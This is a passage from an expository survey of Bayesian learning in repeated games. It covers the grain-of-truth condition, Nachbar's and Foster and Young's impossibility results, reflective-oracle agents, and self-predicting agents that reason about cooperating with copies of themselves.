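- **Hopeful players.** Each gives a probability of 50% to the other never defecting first, 25% to a first defection in round 1, 12.5% to round 2, and so on. Cooperating until the other defects is worth about 20 in total, compared with 13 for defecting at once. Both cooperate, and after five rounds each is 97% sure that the other will never defect first.
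- **Suspicious players.** Each gives 90% to the other first defecting in round 10, 9% to never, and 1% to all other dates together. When round 9 arrives, defecting is worth about 14 from then on and waiting about 13. Both defect in round 9 and in every later round.

In both cases, the players end up predicting each other perfectly and playing an equilibrium of the repeated game. The hopeful players get 3 per round forever and the suspicious ones get 1. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to both pairs.

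The set of strategies is also very narrow. If Bob defects once by accident and then goes back to cooperating, Ann can't update on his behavior because her prior assigns it zero probability.

### Why most sets of strategies leave out their own best responses

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that having the players consider more strategies often fails to solve this problem, because the players then choose strategies that their opponents were certain they wouldn't use.

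A 1996 working-paper version illustrates the problem with matching pennies. Ann and Bob each consider three strategies possible for the other: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin flip in every round. If Bob uses any of these, Ann will learn to predict him. But none of the three is a best response to her beliefs, because none uses what she learns. One best response is to show the side Bob showed in the first round in every later round. Bob's equivalent is to show the opposite of Ann's first coin in every later round.

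Suppose both start with heads. From round 2 on, Ann shows heads and Bob shows tails, so she loses every round. After two rounds she has seen one head and one tail from Bob, which rules out both constant strategies. She is now certain that he is flipping a fair coin, however many tails he shows in a row. Every choice is equally good against a fair coin, so she sees no reason to change. Nachbar points out that flipping a coin is optimal for Ann only if she gives zero probability to both constant strategies. The players in this example could reach the equilibrium only if they were certain of it before the first round.

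Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result. Take any two sets of strategies, one that Ann might use and one that Bob might use. In a large class of repeated games, no prior beliefs allow these sets to have all of the following properties:

- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to predict the other.
- **Consistency.** Each player's own set contains a best response to that player's beliefs, or strategies that come as close to one as we like.
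- **Diversity.** If a set contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains a definite one that always picks an action the first would choose with at least some minimum probability. If one player can use a definite strategy, the other can use simple translations of it, such as showing tails whenever the first strategy would show heads.

Sets defined by a limit on complexity meet the diversity condition, such as the set of all strategies that remember only the last five rounds, or the set of all strategies that an ordinary program can carry out.

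The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin" of each definite strategy. In matching pennies, an evil twin of Ann's strategy is any strategy of Bob's that always wins against it. The diversity condition guarantees that Bob's set contains one. If Ann could learn to predict it, she would see that she was about to lose every round, so her strategy couldn't be a best response. If she couldn't learn to predict it, learnability would fail. Randomising doesn't help her, because a randomising strategy can be optimal only if the definite choices it mixes are optimal too.

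Adding more complicated strategies to the sets doesn't help either, because the best response then becomes more complicated too. In Nachbar's simplest case, each player believes that the other repeats a fixed habit, such as showing heads 60% of the time, but both are actually learning. Like level-k players, each in effect assumes that they are more sophisticated than the other.

The theorem doesn't cover every game. If players care mostly about the present, it requires only that neither player has an action that is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does. Defecting is such an action in the prisoner's dilemma, so the theorem doesn't cover that game. To hold however patient the players are, the theorem also requires that the most a player can guarantee with a definite choice is less than the most a player can always get by knowing the opponent's odds. In matching pennies,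 a definite choice guarantees only −1, while a player who knows the odds can always average at least 0. The stag hunt doesn't meet this second condition because both amounts equal the payoff from hunting hares.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's learning requirement is too strong because players only need to be able to learn the optimal strategies in the sets, not every strategy. Norman shows that this weaker requirement is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

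### When players don't know each other's tastes

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether some unusual prior could let players learn to predict each other in matching pennies. Foster and Young ruled this out for players with slightly uncertain payoffs in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). Their result applies to any prior and any method of learning from the other player's actions.

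In their example, Ann and Bob play matching pennies for snacks. If both show heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Ann shows heads and Bob shows tails, she buys him a cola, and if she shows tails and he shows heads, she buys him a bag of crisps. Neither knows exactly how much the other likes each snack.

Suppose losing is worth −1 to Bob and winning is worth 1, or 1.03 if the prize is crisps. He is indifferent between heads and tails only if he thinks Ann will show heads with probability 2.03/4.03, or about 0.5037. At any other probability, one side is strictly better, and a perfectly rational player always shows that side.

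After any given history of play, Bob's forecast is a single number. It can't depend on how much he likes crisps, because his tastes tell him nothing about Ann. There are infinitely many possible histories, but they can be listed one by one, and so can the forecasts. If Bob's tastes come from a continuous range, the chance that they match any of those forecasts exactly is zero, so he will never be indifferent, and neither will Ann. If both of their forecasts were accurate, each would know which side the other was about to show, and whoever was going to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be forecasting badly in every round.

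This argument assumes that the players care only about the current round. Foster and Young give a longer argument for patient players. If both players forecast well, neither can expect to gain much, and if either were predictable, the other would take advantage. Both would therefore have to randomise for many rounds in a row. Ann would then have to be exactly indifferent between showing heads in all of those rounds and showing tails in all of them, which again has probability zero.

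The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which both players randomize over all their options in every equilibrium. Before play begins, each payoff shifts by a small random amount, which only the player who receives that payoff learns. With probability 1, at least one player then never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to equilibrium. The published version describes the forecasts as substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

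An outside observer might not notice any of this. In matching pennies, if each player responds only to how often the other has shown heads so far, the overall frequencies approach those of the equilibrium, even though the players hardly ever randomise. Foster and Young also assume that players act on the smallest difference in payoff. Their theorem therefore doesn't apply to players who make noisy best responses, because they would randomise when heads and tails have nearly equal payoffs.

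### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues avoid both impossibility results by considering all the strategies that a program can carry out with the help of one shared reflective oracle. This set includes every strategy that an ordinary program can play. They show in several steps that it also includes the best responses of players who consider the whole set possible:

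1. List all the programs that can query the oracle. Some of them may run forever without choosing an action, but the oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so every program on the list counts as a complete strategy.
2. Give each program a positive weight, such as 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second and so on. The weighted mixture of all the strategies is itself one that a program with the oracle can play.
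3. Let Ann believe that Bob plays this mixture. By querying the oracle, she can work out the probability of anything he might do next to any accuracy she likes.
4. Ann can then estimate the value of each action. She can ignore the distant future because it adds almost nothing to the total. To choose between two actions, she queries the oracle about a program that compares them, as Fallenstein and colleagues' agents do.
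5. A program with the oracle can carry out all of this, so Ann's best response is on the list. Bob's prior therefore gives it a positive weight. By the same reasoning, Ann's prior includes Bob's best response.

Without the oracle, the argument fails at its first two steps. No program can list all and only the ordinary programs that always choose an action, and a mixture of everything on such a list would be too complicated for any program on the list to play.

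Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because the set fails the first half of the diversity condition. One strategy in the set asks the oracle in round n what program n would do next, and then does the opposite. Any definite strategy in the set is on the list of programs, say at number 50. In round 50, the contrary strategy is certain to act differently from it. So no definite strategy in the set always picks an action that the contrary one might choose.

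An indifferent player could optimally follow a definite rule, such as always showing heads when the two sides are equally good. But no program with the oracle can follow it in every case, because no number of queries can confirm an exact tie. The programs instead rely on the oracle's answer, which may be random, so Bayesian players can end up randomising in matching pennies even though their beliefs don't require it.

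Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because a program must be able to calculate the payoffs, and a payoff drawn from a continuous range almost certainly has an endless string of digits that no program can produce. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle has enough freedom in filling in the missing probabilities to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. Players who form their beliefs separately have nothing to make those values equal, so the solution depends heavily on the players sharing an oracle.

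### Known games and unknown games

Wyeth and colleagues prove two convergence results under different assumptions about the players. In the first, the players know they are in a repeated game, know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. Their prior is the mixture of all the strategies on the list, and they always choose a best response to their beliefs. Since their priors contain a grain of truth, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually show heads about half the time.

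In the second result, the players don't know the game and may not know that other players exist. They see only their own observations and rewards. The game can be any game that a program could run, including one that never repeats a situation. Best responses to beliefs no longer guarantee convergence, because a player may never try an action that seems too dangerous. If Ann thinks a door might lead to a room with no rewards and no way out, she may avoid it forever, even if it leads to the best rewards in the game.

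Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, which makes players explore. Ann draws one possible environment at random, with probabilities given by her current beliefs. She acts for a while as if she were certain it was the true one, then updates her beliefs on everything she has seen and draws again. If she draws an environment in which the door is safe, she will go through it.

She has to follow each draw long enough to learn something useful. How long depends on how much she cares about the future. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, 7 rounds cover more than half of the remaining value and 44 rounds cover 99%. Over time, the share left uncovered has to shrink towards zero.

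| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| **Players observe** | everyone's actions | their own observations and rewards |
| **Players choose** | a best response to their beliefs | by Thompson sampling |
| **Result** | with probability 1, play eventually stays close to an ε-Nash equilibrium | the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 |

The players in the second result give up some expected payoff to explore, so they aren't optimal by their own beliefs. The 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein already contained a version of this result. According to Wyeth and colleagues, that paper did not fully prove the first result, which is the problem Kalai and Lehrer had posed.

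### What the convergence theorems leave out

Neither result gives a rate of convergence. In the known game, Ann's total error is bounded, but the bound grows the further down the list Bob's strategy is. If it is program number 100, with a weight of 1/2^100, she could be off by 0.1 or more in up to about 3,500 rounds. The bound also doesn't restrict when those rounds occur. Bob's program might behave predictably for a million rounds and then do something new.

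The results don't guarantee cooperation either. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so players can converge to equilibrium and still defect forever. The outcome can depend heavily on the players' priors, as the hopeful and suspicious players above show. With a reflective oracle, it can also depend on which oracle the players share.

The theorems also do not provide a usable algorithm. Wyeth and colleagues show that the Thompson-sampling strategies can be limit-computable, but, as with the oracle itself, there is no way to know how close an approximation is. They describe computability theory as only a conceptual tool in this work.

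### Why finite levels don't provide a grain of truth

I-POMDP agents are also Bayesian learners, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open whether and when these agents reach an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's grain-of-truth condition helps explain why this is hard to settle. Two agents with finitely nested beliefs can't both have the other's true model among those beliefs, so they both meet the condition only if a lower-level model happens to predict the same behaviour as the true one. This happens in the stag hunt, but it isn't guaranteed in matching pennies, where behaviour changes from level to level.

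Including a random model as a precaution doesn't solve the problem. If Ann thinks Bob might be flipping a fair coin, she gives every finite sequence of his moves a probability above zero. But if he always shows tails, the fair-coin model gives his moves a probability of 1/2 after one round, 1/1,024 after ten and about 1 in 10^30 after a hundred. The grain of truth condition requires the probability of Bob's moves to stay above some fixed fraction of its true value however long the game lasts, and here it shrinks towards zero.

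Ann could add a model in which Bob has a fixed but unknown habit. She would then learn to predict a Bob who always shows tails, but not necessarily one who reacts to her. Nachbar's theorem suggests that this problem will persist in games like matching pennies. As long as the list of strategies includes simple variations of each one, the best responses to those strategies will tend not to be on the list.

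Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi want an I-POMDP agent to do well against the opponents it expects. They don't regard equilibrium as the aim, and the agent can do well without ever reaching one.

### Agents that predict their own actions

So far, every learner has predicted the other players and treated its own choices separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents.

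One reason to do this is that planning takes a lot of computation. With three actions per step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten actions, even before counting the observations that could follow each action. A self-predicting agent can compare just the three immediate actions, assuming it will afterwards behave as it usually does. Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, called Self-AIXI, in 2023. It is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that plans optimally for a prior over all computable environments. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes a self-predicting agent, so that its beliefs about itself can be correct. They did not prove that it eventually acts as well as an agent that plans in full.

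Self-prediction also lets Ann treat her own choice as evidence about Bob's. This matters most in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose Ann isn't certain that Bob is a copy, and has these beliefs about a single round:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Ann defects** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If she cooperates, she should expect Bob to cooperate with probability 0.8, which gives her 2.4 on average with the payoffs used above. If she defects, she should expect him to defect with probability 0.8, which gives her 1.8, so she cooperates. In general, she should cooperate if she thinks the chance that Bob will do the same as she does is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

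This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what the action causes. Ann's choice has no effect on Bob's, so a causal reasoner would treat his chance of cooperating as fixed at 0.5, which makes cooperating worth 1.5 and defecting worth 3. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents reason causally, which is why they defect even against identical programs. Supporters of causal decision theory can also point out that if Bob cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

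### Where the correlation comes from

In the framework, Ann's beliefs about her similarity to Bob come from a prior that favours simple universes. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to write down. A universe with two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits to describe, while one with two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000, because the program only has to be written once. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the universe with copies has a far higher prior probability than any single universe with unrelated agents.

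*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a prior of this kind always creates some correlation between an agent's behaviour and its surroundings. The proof doesn't show that the correlation is strong enough for cooperation, which in the example requires a 71% chance of a match. Bob can differ from Ann in far more ways than he can be her copy, and together these can have a lot of weight in the prior.

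Two new equilibrium concepts account for correlations between agents' actions. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely its actions correlate with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the strategies are optimal given how similar the agents really are. If the agents' hypotheses contain a grain of truth, the agents are guaranteed to end up close to a subjective embedded equilibrium.

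The word "subjective" matters because an agent that always cooperates sees whether its partner cooperates too, but never sees what the partner would have done if the agent had defected. Ann may cooperate forever because she overestimates how similar Bob is to her, or defect forever because she underestimates it. Either way, her forecasts of what actually happens can be perfectly accurate.

### Infinite-order theory of mind and foundation models

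To give their agents a grain of truth, Meulemans, Nasser and their co-authors again use a reflective oracle. The agents' hypotheses then include universes that contain other agents of the same kind, along with all computable universes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the result as infinite-order theory of mind, because the agents' beliefs are consistent with each other at every order, as in a Nash equilibrium. There is no highest level at which an agent has to stop, but an agent doesn't work through infinitely many steps of "she thinks that he thinks" either.

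The paper contrasts this with learning-aware algorithms in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which account for how an agent's actions will affect what others learn. These algorithms often assume that the other agents are not doing the same, so in level-k terms, each agent treats itself as one level above the rest.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also compares its idealised agents with AI systems built on foundation models, which are large networks first trained to predict text or other data. Like the idealised agents, such a network can predict both an agent's actions and its observations. Agents built on the same foundation model are a natural example of the similarity that the theory relies on. After this first stage of training, developers usually treat the predictive network only as a starting point and reinforce whatever earned rewards in the past. The paper criticises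 this practice and argues that agents should instead use their predictions to anticipate how others will change.

The comparison is limited because a trained network has no reflective oracle, so it can at most imitate the idealised agents. There is also no guarantee that it will assign any probability to what another learning network actually does. Two agents built on the same model may also behave differently if they have different instructions or have seen different things. Developers could test part of the theory by checking whether agents that predict their own actions forecast their copies' actions more accurately, and whether they then cooperate more often with copies than with strangers.
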